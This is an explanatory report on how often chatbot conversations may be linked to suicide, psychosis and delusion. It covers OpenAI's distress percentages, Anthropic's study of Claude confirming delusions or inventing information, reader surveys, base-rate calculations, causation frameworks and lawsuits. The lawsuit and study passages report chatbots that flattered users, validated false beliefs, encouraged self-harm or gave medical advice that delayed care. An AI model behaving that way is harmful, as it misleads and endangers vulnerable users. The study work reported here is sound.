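Platformer hoped OpenAI would publish new data within six months to a year to show whether its changes had made the problems less common. By October 2026, almost a year later, OpenAI had published a good deal about its safeguards but apparently had not updated the three percentages for all users.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users and described parental controls, a planned feature for alerting a trusted contact, and the lawsuits against the company. It gave no new estimate of how many users were in distress. Applying the old 0.07% to the larger number gives 630,000 people, but this assumes that the percentage hadn't changed. OpenAI later reported that safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, which again concerns replies, not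 how many people need them. The company has also released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, but a report on one age group can't be used to update the figures for everyone.

There may be no good earlier figure either. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when ChatGPT was already offering to help users talk to spirits or plan a suicide. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for self-harm or distress. Any new percentages OpenAI publishes may not show a trend, because the company warns that changes in its methods could make them hard to compare with the first ones.

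### Anthropic's study of Claude

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has looked at what its chatbot said as well as what users said. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They use the term to mean that a person's beliefs become less accurate, or that their judgments or actions stop reflecting their own values.

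To protect users' privacy, software analyzed the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were very unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for three kinds of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the rating was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

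| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or gives invented information | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) |
| Value judgment | User systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | User leaves many decisions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% (1 in 5,600) |

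"Potential" means that a conversation could lead to the distortion, whether or not it did. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to the doctor, where the patient depends on the doctor's knowledge and control of medicines. That creates a potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor doesn't harm the patient. Anthropic states in its summary that it can't directly confirm harm from these conversations. The news site Futurism nevertheless mentioned suicides and murder, then presented the 1-in-1,300 figure as a sign of "just how widespread the issue really is".

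Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things, though the figures are close. OpenAI counts users who show possible signs of illness, whatever ChatGPT replies, while Anthropic counts conversations in which Claude's reply could mislead someone, whether or not the person is ill. Converting a share of conversations into a share of users requires knowing how the severe conversations are spread among users. For example, 1,300 people might each have ten conversations in a week, with ten of the 13,000 conversations being severe. If one person had all ten, 1 in 1,300 users is affected. If ten people had one each, it is 1 in 130.

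The figures for distortion that seems to have happened come closer to a harm rate. In some conversations, users appeared to have ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of beliefs that Claude had supported. Sharma and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, because people often don't notice a distortion or don't return to the chat to mention it. But the model that classified the conversations can also produce false positives. About 0.49% of conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. If the model wrongly found signs of actual distortion in one in ten of those, its errors would account for the entire 0.048% of conversations in which it found such signs.

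Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model could pass it while often confusing moderate with severe. Moderate reality distortion potential was about five times as common as severe. If the model rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up about half of its severe ratings. It would also have missed some severe conversations, and the screening step lost a little over 10% of the conversations that should have received the full rating. The researchers warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

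The results also depend on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where moderate or severe potential of any kind was rare. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate was about 8%. A chatbot that people use mainly for company could therefore have a much higher overall rate even if it replied exactly as Claude does. The researchers calculate that, at Claude's rate, a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. That number could be far too low or too high for a product with different users.

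To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise continued over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. A shift towards the riskiest topics can't fully explain it either, because the share also rose within those topics.

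One remaining explanation is that people changed which conversations they rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 20 have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes, 500 rated conversations remain, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 2% to 4% even though the number is still 20. Anthropic mentions this possibility and concludes that it can't tell which explanations are right.

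The ratings help explain why incident records contain so few of these cases, since people who are pleased with a conversation have no reason to complain, sue or call a journalist. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Even users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them rated their conversations favourably.

### Asking people about their friends

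Researchers can use surveys to look for harm outside the conversations, but they need a very large sample to measure a rare problem. One solution is to ask each person about everyone they know, which epidemiologists call the *network scale-up method*. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander used a simple version in 2025 for *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers whether they, or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis. Readers didn't know the topic before they started, so those with a case to report had no special reason to take part.

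Alexander received 4,156 responses. He assumed each respondent had about 50 family members and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends, which gives 4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people. Respondents reported 77 cases among these people, or about 1 in 8,000. He treated this as a yearly incidence because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

He then tested the method by asking how many people in the same circle had an identical twin or were called Michael, since he could look up the true rates. The survey gave 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This suggests that 150 is a reasonable guess for the size of the circle. If respondents had been thinking of only 75 people each, the survey's figure for Michaels would have been about half the true rate.

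But the checks don't show that the method works for psychosis. People know their friends' names but may never hear about a friend's delusions, especially if the friend recovers or withdraws. If they hear about only one case in five, the true figure is 1 in 1,600. Alexander accepts this objection and describes his figure as covering only psychosis severe enough for friends to notice.

Mistaken reports also matter much more for a rare condition. If 1% of respondents wrongly reported one case each, they would add about 42 to the count. That would barely change the total of roughly 7,500 Michaels, but it would account for more than half of the 77 cases of psychosis.

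People may also forget older cases or misremember when they happened. Alexander's question didn't limit answers to the past year, so if the 77 cases built up over two years, the yearly incidence is half as high. Some of the 623,400 people never use chatbots. If only half the group uses them, the rate per user doubles to about 1 in 4,000.

The definition of AI psychosis has the largest effect. Alexander could classify 66 of the descriptions that respondents gave. Six didn't seem psychotic at all, such as people who treated a chatbot as a romantic partner. He sorted the other 60 into four groups:

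| Person described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had another major risk factor, such as drug use | 19 |
| Had no known risk factor and became somewhat eccentric | 16 |
| Had no known risk factor and became fully psychotic | 6 |

Counting only the six cases in the last group, Alexander estimated an incidence of 1 in 100,000 people a year, a tenth of his looser figure. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 240,000 through chance alone. The group may also be too large, because respondents may not know about a friend's earlier diagnosis or drug use. The strict figure helps estimate how often chatbots make apparently healthy people psychotic, but it leaves out 19 people who were already ill and whose condition a chatbot may have worsened.

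Alexander thinks his readers are unrepresentative but isn't sure in which direction. They use AI more than most people and may be more drawn to unusual ideas, but they are also richer, better educated and better informed about how chatbots work. He presents the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, for lack of anything better. That seems fair for cases that friends notice and connect with AI, but the total including other cases is uncertain even to an order of magnitude.

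Alexander's looser figure is almost the same as Vanderbilt's, which is 28 of 215,712 patients, or 1 in 7,700. The two figures don't confirm each other, because the hospital counted only psychiatric patients, who should have a much higher rate than people's friends. OpenAI's figure is much higher, at 1 in 1,400 users a week, but it doesn't contradict Alexander's because it includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT and whose friends may not know they are ill.

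### Accounts from people who say chatbots harmed them

Some surveys contain much more detail about each case but can't give a rate. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes responses that the Human Line Project collected between August 2025 and February 2026 through a form on its website, where people could describe harm to themselves or someone close to them. After the researchers removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, 185 accounts remained, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and others.

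Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account. They found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, and 50 of those described the chatbot as validating the person's beliefs. The most common theme, in 47 cases, was that the AI was conscious. More than half the accounts mentioned isolation, a third mentioned a broken relationship, 17% mentioned a lost job, and four described a suicide.

The raters agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present (kappa 0.52), because many accounts were too short to show how firmly someone held a belief. They also had no medical records to check diagnoses against. The form's wording affected some results. It asked relatives directly whether the person had become isolated, and isolation was 54 percentage points more common in their accounts than in first-hand ones. Only eight accounts mentioned a recovery, but other people may have recovered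 after filling in the form, or recovered without mentioning it.

Morrin and colleagues state that their results do not show how common these harms are or whether chatbots caused them. Dividing 185 accounts by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would give about one in five million, but that figure would mainly reflect how few people had heard of the form.

The accounts still help to compare the severity of cases in different records. Suicide features in 2% of these accounts, compared with 57% of the news articles Chung and colleagues collected that had a coded outcome. Neither percentage applies to chatbot harms in general, because journalists are more likely to report deaths, while people who have died can't fill in a form and their families may prefer to speak to a lawyer. But the difference suggests that news coverage gives a very incomplete picture of the people who believe a chatbot has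 harmed them, most of whom survive but lose relationships, jobs or money.

In the 84 accounts that gave a duration, symptoms lasted a median of four months. If people with psychosis or mania showed signs to ChatGPT in every week of a four-month episode, OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% would correspond to about 0.2% of users over a year. This is only a rough guide, because people whose symptoms pass quickly are less likely to fill in a form, and many of the 185 had no delusions.

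In the accounts that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. The researchers point out that OpenAI had released an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April and had let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations. The timing is consistent with these changes contributing to the harm, but people may also be most likely to report recent events, and the form opened in August. More people were also using chatbots by then.

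### Do heavy users become ill, or do ill people become heavy users?

A survey of people who aren't reporting a harm can compare those who have symptoms with those who don't. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25, recruited through the survey site Prolific in July 2025. Removing careless and incomplete responses left 952 people, of whom 846 had used generative AI.

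Everyone answered a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were. Buck and Maheux classed people who scored 20 or more as at elevated risk of psychosis. A high score means that a clinical assessment is more likely to find a risk, but it doesn't mean that the person is psychotic, or even that a clinician would consider them at high risk.

| Among people who had used AI | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio |
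|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
| Start six or more conversations a day | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 |
| Spend more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 (not significant) |
| See AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
| Agree that AI provides facts about how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% | 6.32 |

The paper's abstract lists using AI for more than 30 minutes among the habits significantly more common in the elevated-risk group, but the detailed results show no significant difference in this habit.

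The survey can't show whether heavy chatbot use or the unusual experiences came first. Heavy use might cause the experiences, but people who already have them might turn to chatbots for an explanation or company. A third factor, such as loneliness or lack of sleep, could lead to both. Buck and Maheux leave all these possibilities open.

Of the 113 people who used chatbots several times a day, 53 (47%) were at elevated risk, compared with 188 of the other 732 (26%). These numbers are compatible with very different amounts of harm. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it put about 24 of the 113 at elevated risk (53 minus 26% of 113). It put none there if the difference arose only because people at risk use chatbots more. Heavy use could even have helped some people, if the tendency of people at risk to use chatbots more was strong enough to hide the benefit.

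People who had never used generative AI had an average symptom score of 13.1, against 13.9 for users, so there was no sign that using AI at all went with more symptoms. But only 106 people had never used it, and users' true average could be anywhere from 2.6 points lower to 4.3 points higher than theirs. A small effect on everyone, or a large effect on a few, would not show up in this comparison.

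The questions about AI also overlap with the psychosis questionnaire. Someone who generally suspects that others want to harm them will probably agree with a statement that AI reveals how others are trying to harm them. The two scales would then be correlated even if chatbots had changed nobody's beliefs. People can also agree with other statements without having anything like a delusion. In the low-risk group, 14.7% agreed that AI is basically a way for the powerful to try to gain control of the world, which some people hold as a political opinion.

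The choice of question can also greatly change the apparent size of the problem. Across both groups, 60 of the 846 users (7.1%) agreed that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them. That is about 100 times OpenAI's weekly figure for possible signs of psychosis or mania. Most of the gap probably comes from the difference between agreeing with a statement on a form and showing signs of an emergency in a conversation, though young people who take paid surveys online also differ from ChatGPT's users as a whole.

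## How many suicides and psychotic episodes would happen among users anyway?

Some chatbot users would die by suicide or become psychotic each year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. We can estimate how many from the number of users and the *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurs in a comparable population, regardless of any effect chatbots have.

### Suicides among ChatGPT's users

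WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021*, the latest set of global estimates from the World Health Organization, puts the number of suicides that year at 727,000. The rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). These figures predate ChatGPT, so it can't have affected them. OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If they die by suicide at the world rate, the expected number is:

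**1.2 billion × 8.9 / 100,000 = 106,800 deaths a year**

That is about 2,050 a week, all of them people who had used ChatGPT in the week before they died.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar calculation in a 2025 interview (Roytburg, 2025, *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched*). He started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, supposed that 10% of those people used ChatGPT, and concluded that about 1,500 people a week might have talked to it and then killed themselves. The 10% was reasonable at the time, since *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. But the paper also finds that self-expression was a small share of use, so many of the 1,500 may never have mentioned their distress to ChatGPT.

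The expected number of deaths depends on who the users are:

| Assumption | Suicides per 100,000 | Expected suicides a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion users, world rate | 8.9 | 106,800 |
| Only 1 billion different people, world rate | 8.9 | 89,000 |
| 1.2 billion users, Eastern Mediterranean rate | 4.0 | 48,000 |
| 1.2 billion users, African rate | 11.5 | 138,000 |
| 1.2 billion users, world rate for people aged 15 and over | about 12 | 144,000 |
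| 1.2 billion users, US rate | 13.7 | 164,400 |
| 243 million American users of any chatbot, US rate | 13.7 | 33,300 |

The second row allows for double counting. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that someone who has two accounts, or uses ChatGPT on two devices without logging in, may be counted twice. Nobody has published a reliable number of distinct users, so the 1 billion is invented.

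The regional rates come from Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025). The rate for people aged 15 and over is a rough calculation that leaves out the quarter of the world's population under 15, few of whom die by suicide. The US rate is for 2024 and comes from *Suicide Deaths* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy organisation. It is a poor guide to ChatGPT's users as a whole, because more than half of them mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). It is better suited to the last row, which uses Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of how many Americans used a chatbot each week in December 2025.

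Users are also younger than average. Quartz reports that adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages in a sample from ChatGPT users who had given their age. This changes the estimate only slightly. In 2024 the American suicide rate was 15.7 per 100,000 at ages 18 to 25 and 18.0 at ages 26 to 44, but 5.7 among adolescents. If a fifth of American users were adolescents and the rest were split evenly between the two adult groups, the expected number of deaths would be 35,500 instead of 33,300. The sex ratio can matter more, because American men die by suicide about four times as often as women. For an app whose American users were 70% female, the expected rate would be 10.6 per 100,000.

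All of these adjustments leave the worldwide figure in the tens of thousands or low hundreds of thousands.

### New psychotic disorders

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combines studies of how many adults aged 18 to 64 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. It gives an average of 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would have 319,200 new cases a year, or between 264,000 and 380,400 using the ends of the interval.

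The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval describes the average across studies and the studies differed greatly. Of the 177 studies, 140 took place in Europe and only two in Africa. For psychotic disorders not linked to mood, studies based on registers of a whole health system found rates almost ten times as high as studies that counted people arriving at a particular service.

Scott Alexander's survey for Astral Codex Ten gave a strict estimate of 1 case of AI psychosis per 100,000 people a year, which is about 4% of the normal incidence of psychotic disorders. His looser estimate of 1 in 10,000 is about 38% of the normal incidence, but it includes people who were already ill. If chatbots caused every case in the strict estimate, incidence would rise from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000, which is well within the confidence interval. Chatbots may also have caused none of these cases,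 and respondents may have noticed friends who would have become psychotic anyway and happened to be using a chatbot.

### How many would have talked to a chatbot first?

Most news stories describe someone who confided in a chatbot and then died or became psychotic. To estimate how often this would happen by coincidence, we assume that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, that suicide and psychosis occur among them at the base rates above, and that ChatGPT has no effect on them. We also need to know what share of the users who died or became psychotic would have shown signs of distress to ChatGPT in the week before the death or the start of the illness. Nobody has measured this share, so the table uses several values.

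| Share who showed signs in the week before | Suicides | New psychotic disorders |
|---|---|---|
| Same as all users in a week (0.15% for suicide, 0.07% for psychosis or mania) | 160 | 220 |
| 1% | 1,070 | 3,190 |
| 10% | 10,700 | 31,900 |
| 30% | 32,000 | 95,800 |

The top row uses OpenAI's weekly percentages and is probably far too low, because people close to suicide or psychosis are much more likely than the average user to mention it. The bottom row may be too high, because the 30.1% of new patients in the German psychotherapy clinic who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health had done so at some point, not necessarily in a particular week.

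Even the number in the top row exceeds the 36 cases of all kinds that Chung and colleagues found in the news. A few dozen deaths after conversations about suicide are no evidence that chatbots raise the suicide rate, since many more would occur by coincidence. What the chatbot said in those conversations still matters for judging individual cases.

The blogger Andy Masley applies similar reasoning to the wave of "spiritual delusions" about AI that people reported in April and May 2025. He argues that ChatGPT's weekly users had doubled around then, so the number of users prone to delusions would have doubled too. OpenAI had also released its excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April. Growth in use could explain a doubling of cases but not a tenfold rise, and nobody counted the cases well enough to tell which happened.

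The same growth raises the expected number of suicides among users. At the world suicide rate, that number was 71,200 a year when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 80,100 when it had 900 million in February 2026. It is now 106,800. Families and lawyers would therefore have come across about 50% more suicides among users per month than a year earlier, even if ChatGPT had harmed nobody in either year.

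### Why a thousand extra deaths could go unnoticed

The small number of reported deaths doesn't show that chatbots are safe. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 1,070 more people would die each year. A 1% rise in new psychotic disorders would mean about 3,190 more cases. Most of these deaths and illnesses would look like the much larger number that would have happened anyway, and the families might never suspect the chatbot.

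Worldwide statistics are too imprecise to reveal such a change. HealthDay's *1990 to 2021 Saw Global Decline in Mortality Rate for Suicide* reports another research group's estimate of 746,000 suicides in 2021, which is 19,000 more than the WHO's figure for that year. That gap is about 18 times as large as the 1,070 extra deaths.

American death records are more precise, but the number of suicides changes from year to year for many reasons. A 1% rise in risk among 243 million American users would add about 330 deaths. Chance alone typically moves the national total by about that much from one year to the next (√(2 × 48,824) ≈ 310, where 48,824 is the number of suicides in 2024).

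The underlying risk does change, however. *Suicide rate falls slightly in 2024* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2025) reports that the American rate rose 37% between 2000 and 2018, an average of 1.8% a year. It then fell 5% by 2020, climbed to 14.3 per 100,000 in 2022, and fell to 14.1 in 2023 and 13.7 in 2024. There were about 500 fewer deaths in 2024 than in 2023. HealthDay (2025) reports that Katherine Keyes, a public health professor at Columbia University, said it was unclear whether the decline was "a blip on the radar". If chatbots raised the risk among today's American users by 2%, the roughly 670 extra deaths would turn a fall of 500 into a small rise. Nobody could attribute the difference to chatbots without knowing what the total would otherwise have been.

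The recent fall in suicides also doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that only 34 million Americans used a chatbot each week at the start of 2024. At the national rate, about 4,700 of them would die by suicide in a year. Even a 10% rise in their risk would have added only 470 deaths, or about 1% of the national total. KFF suggests other reasons for the fall, including a crisis line that opened in July 2022 and the end of the pandemic.

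Trends among young people are no easier to interpret. The American suicide rate at ages 10 to 24 rose 62% between 2007 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and has fallen since, according to the government report *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group*. Timing alone is a poor guide to the effect of chatbots, because here it would suggest that they prevent suicide. Trends also differ between regions. The global rate fell 35% between 2000 and 2021, while the rate in the Americas rose 17%, according to a WHO passage reproduced on the website Human Progress.

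A very large effect could show up in national figures. If chatbots doubled the risk for 243 million Americans, suicides would rise by about two-thirds, far more than ordinary variation. To find a smaller effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots. The table shows how many people they would have to follow for a year, assuming the American suicide rate, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the usual 5% significance level.

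| True rise in users' risk | Suicides expected among non-users in the study | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 170,000 |
| 10% | 1,650 | 12 million |
| 1% | 158,000 | 1.15 billion |

A large health insurer could detect a doubling of the suicide rate among chatbot users if it knew which of its members used chatbots. No realistic study of this kind could detect a 1% rise, although in a population as large as ChatGPT's users that would mean about a thousand extra suicides a year.

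### Suicidal thoughts in a year and in a week

CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* estimates from survey data that 14.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2024, 4.6 million planned an attempt and 2.2 million made one. These are 5.4%, 1.7% and 0.8% of the country's about 265 million adults. Platformer cites figures showing that 12.6% of people aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide.

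These percentages are much higher than OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. However, the survey covers a year instead of a week, includes thoughts without a plan, and asks everyone directly, whereas OpenAI can count only people who raise the subject with ChatGPT. The gap between 5.4% and 0.15% therefore doesn't show how much healthier ChatGPT's users are, or how many people hide their thoughts from it.

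The closest match is the 1.7% of American adults who made a suicide plan during the year. The weekly share depends on how long people spend planning. If the average were four weeks, about 0.13% of adults would be planning suicide in any given week (1.7% × 4 / 52).

| Average time spent planning | Adults planning in a given week | OpenAI's 0.15% compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.03% | 4.6 times as high |
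| 4 weeks | 0.13% | About the same |
| 12 weeks | 0.39% | 0.4 times as high |

OpenAI's figure therefore doesn't show whether users are more, less or equally suicidal compared with American adults in general. Differences between countries and errors in OpenAI's software add to the uncertainty.

### Users and non-users

The calculations so far assume that users have the same base rates as everyone else, but lonely or ill people may be more likely to use chatbots, especially those designed for company. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 90% of whom were lonely. The reviewers had serious concerns about bias in that survey, and Replika's users may differ greatly from people who use ChatGPT for homework. The link that Buck and Maheux found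 between psychosis risk and frequent chatbot use could also arise because people at risk use chatbots more.

A modest difference in who uses chatbots could matter more than a 1% effect. Suppose 5% of the population has five times the suicide risk of everyone else, and this group makes up 10% of ChatGPT's users. If the other 95% have a risk of 1, the average risk is 1.2 in the population (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5) and 1.4 among users (0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 5). Users would then die by suicide 17% more often than the population, and the expected number of deaths would rise from 106,800 to 124,600. Someone who simply compared users with the population would attribute all 17,800 additional deaths to ChatGPT, although it caused none of them in this example.

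Other differences could hide real harm. Americans aged 80 and over have the highest suicide rate of any age group, and they probably use chatbots less than younger people. Severely depressed people may also stop using chatbots. If the high-risk group made up only 2.5% of users, the average risk among users would be 1.1, or 8% below that of the population. Even if a chatbot then raised every user's risk by 5%, their average risk would still be lower than the population's.

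Researchers can adjust for age, sex and earlier illness if they have the data, but a person's state of mind can change within days. Someone who has just lost a job may sleep badly, spend the night talking to a chatbot and attempt suicide a week later. A study that recorded only the chatbot use and the attempt would make the conversation look like the cause. People who turn to a chatbot because they are in crisis will have a high suicide rate afterwards even if its replies help many of them, just as hospital patients die more often than people who stay at home.

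## When can a harm be blamed on a chatbot?

We can't determine whether a chatbot caused a particular death by comparing users with non-users. We have to compare what happened with a counterfactual, and there are several we could choose.

### Compared with what?

Suppose a man who is thinking about suicide spends an evening talking to a chatbot. Its replies are kind but never suggest that he get help, and he dies the next morning. The table gives four alternatives to that conversation, with an invented outcome for each.

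| Instead of this chatbot | What would have happened | Did the chatbot cause the death? |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | He lies awake alone and dies | No |
| A search engine | He scrolls past the number of a crisis line and dies | No |
| A safer chatbot | It persuades him to call the crisis line, and he lives | Yes |
| A friend | The friend comes over, and he lives | Yes |

A government considering a ban needs to compare what happened with what would have happened without a chatbot, while a company redesigning its product needs to compare it with a safer version. Comparing a chatbot with a friend matters if chatbots replace human company, as families suing OpenAI allege, but it is misleading for someone who had nobody to talk to.

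Legal claims also imply different comparisons. The families suing OpenAI in California accuse it of designing ChatGPT badly, which means comparing ChatGPT with a safer version, and of failing to warn users, which means comparing it with the same version plus a warning. If the man in the example would have ignored a warning, only the design claim applies to his death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a 2026 suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug. The natural comparison in that case is with a doctor.

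### Triggering, worsening, hastening and failing to prevent

A chatbot *triggers* a harm if it starts something that would not otherwise have happened. Tech Justice Law alleges this about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. According to his family's lawyers, he had no history of mental health problems, and ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom.

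*Worsening* means adding to a problem that already exists. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder was already delusional when he confided in ChatGPT. He alleges that it deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The existing problem can also be physical. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man says the chatbot's advice made him delay medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

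*Hastening* brings forward a harm that would have come anyway. If a man who would have died in December dies in June, he loses six months of life, but the number of deaths that year stays the same.

We can say a chatbot failed to prevent a harm only if we compare it with something that would have prevented it, such as a safer chatbot or a friend. If we compare it with no chatbot at all, a chatbot that merely failed to help did not cause the harm.

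News coverage can blur these categories. On 11 June 2026, two outlets reported what appears to be the same lawsuit by a mother whose daughter died by suicide. Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, wrote that ChatGPT allegedly did not do enough to prevent the death, while CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported the claim that the chatbot's design led to it. Someone coding incidents from the news could put this death in either of two categories, depending on which article they read.

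Psychiatrists have long distinguished factors that precipitate an illness from those that perpetuate it. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, note that existing diagnoses may allow for chatbot use as either kind of factor.

### How doctors judge a single case

Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient check whether the symptoms began after the drug, worsened with a higher dose, improved when the patient stopped taking it, and returned when the patient resumed. They also check whether something else could explain the symptoms. The 1981 Naranjo scale turns these checks into ten questions, with points for each answer. A total of 9 or more classifies the drug as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as a probable one, 1 to 4 as a possible one, and 0 or less as a doubtful one.

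The table applies the scale to Ms A, the medical professional who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. Wherever there is doubt, the strict score favors the chatbot and the generous score counts against it.

| Question | Points | Can the records answer it? | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports proved that this reaction occurs? | Yes +1 | Yes: earlier reports exist, but none is conclusive | 0 | 0 |
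| Did it appear after exposure? | Yes +2, no −1 | Yes: she became more convinced as she talked to ChatGPT | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve after exposure stopped? | Yes +1 | No: it improved in hospital, but she was taking an antipsychotic | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when exposure resumed? | Yes +2, no −1 | Partly: it returned, but so did the lost sleep and the stimulant | 0 | +2 |
| Could something else have caused it? | Yes −1, no +2 | Yes: lost sleep and a stimulant | −1 | −1 |
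| Did it return with a placebo? | Yes −1, no +1 | Partly: it returned while she was using GPT-5, which gave little encouragement | −1 | 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level in the body? | Yes +1 | No: a conversation has no equivalent | 0 | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | Yes +1 | Partly: her conviction grew with use, but also with lack of sleep | 0 | +1 |
| Had she reacted this way to a similar product before? | Yes +1 | Yes: she had never been psychotic | 0 | 0 |
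| Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | Yes +1 | Yes: doctors observed her delusions | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **1 (possible)** | **6 (probable)** |

Ms A's doctors had her chat logs and medical history, but these records are clear enough to answer only five of the scale's ten questions. The scale also assumes that everyone who takes a drug gets the same substance. But a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, so two people who each chat for an hour can be exposed to very different content.

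A suicide leaves even less to score, because nobody can observe whether the person would have improved without the chatbot. A death after conversations about suicide would typically get two points for timing and one for objective evidence, and lose one for another possible cause such as depression, for a total of 2, or "possible". If investigators ruled out other causes, the same death would score 5, or "probable". Tech Justice Law states that police found no family or emotional cause for Mathias Habib's death. That doesn't justify the higher score, because failing to find another cause doesn't rule one out.

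The timing score also depends on what we count as the harm. OpenAI says Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT. If that is right, the timing score would be +2 when we count his death as the harm and −1 when we count his suicidal thoughts.

### What the courts have decided

The lawsuits had established very little about causation by early December 2026.

| Case | Alleged harm | Position |
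|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Suicide of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14 | Judge let the suit proceed in May 2025; parties reportedly agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Suicide of Adam Raine, aged 16 | Allegations only; part of a coordinated California proceeding |
| Other coordinated cases against OpenAI | Suicides, delusions and other injuries | Allegations only |
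| Soelberg estate's suit against OpenAI | A man killed his mother and himself | Judge refused to halt the suit; allegations only |
| Eight state attorneys general against OpenAI | False claims of safety, and harm to users | Filed in October 2026; allegations only |

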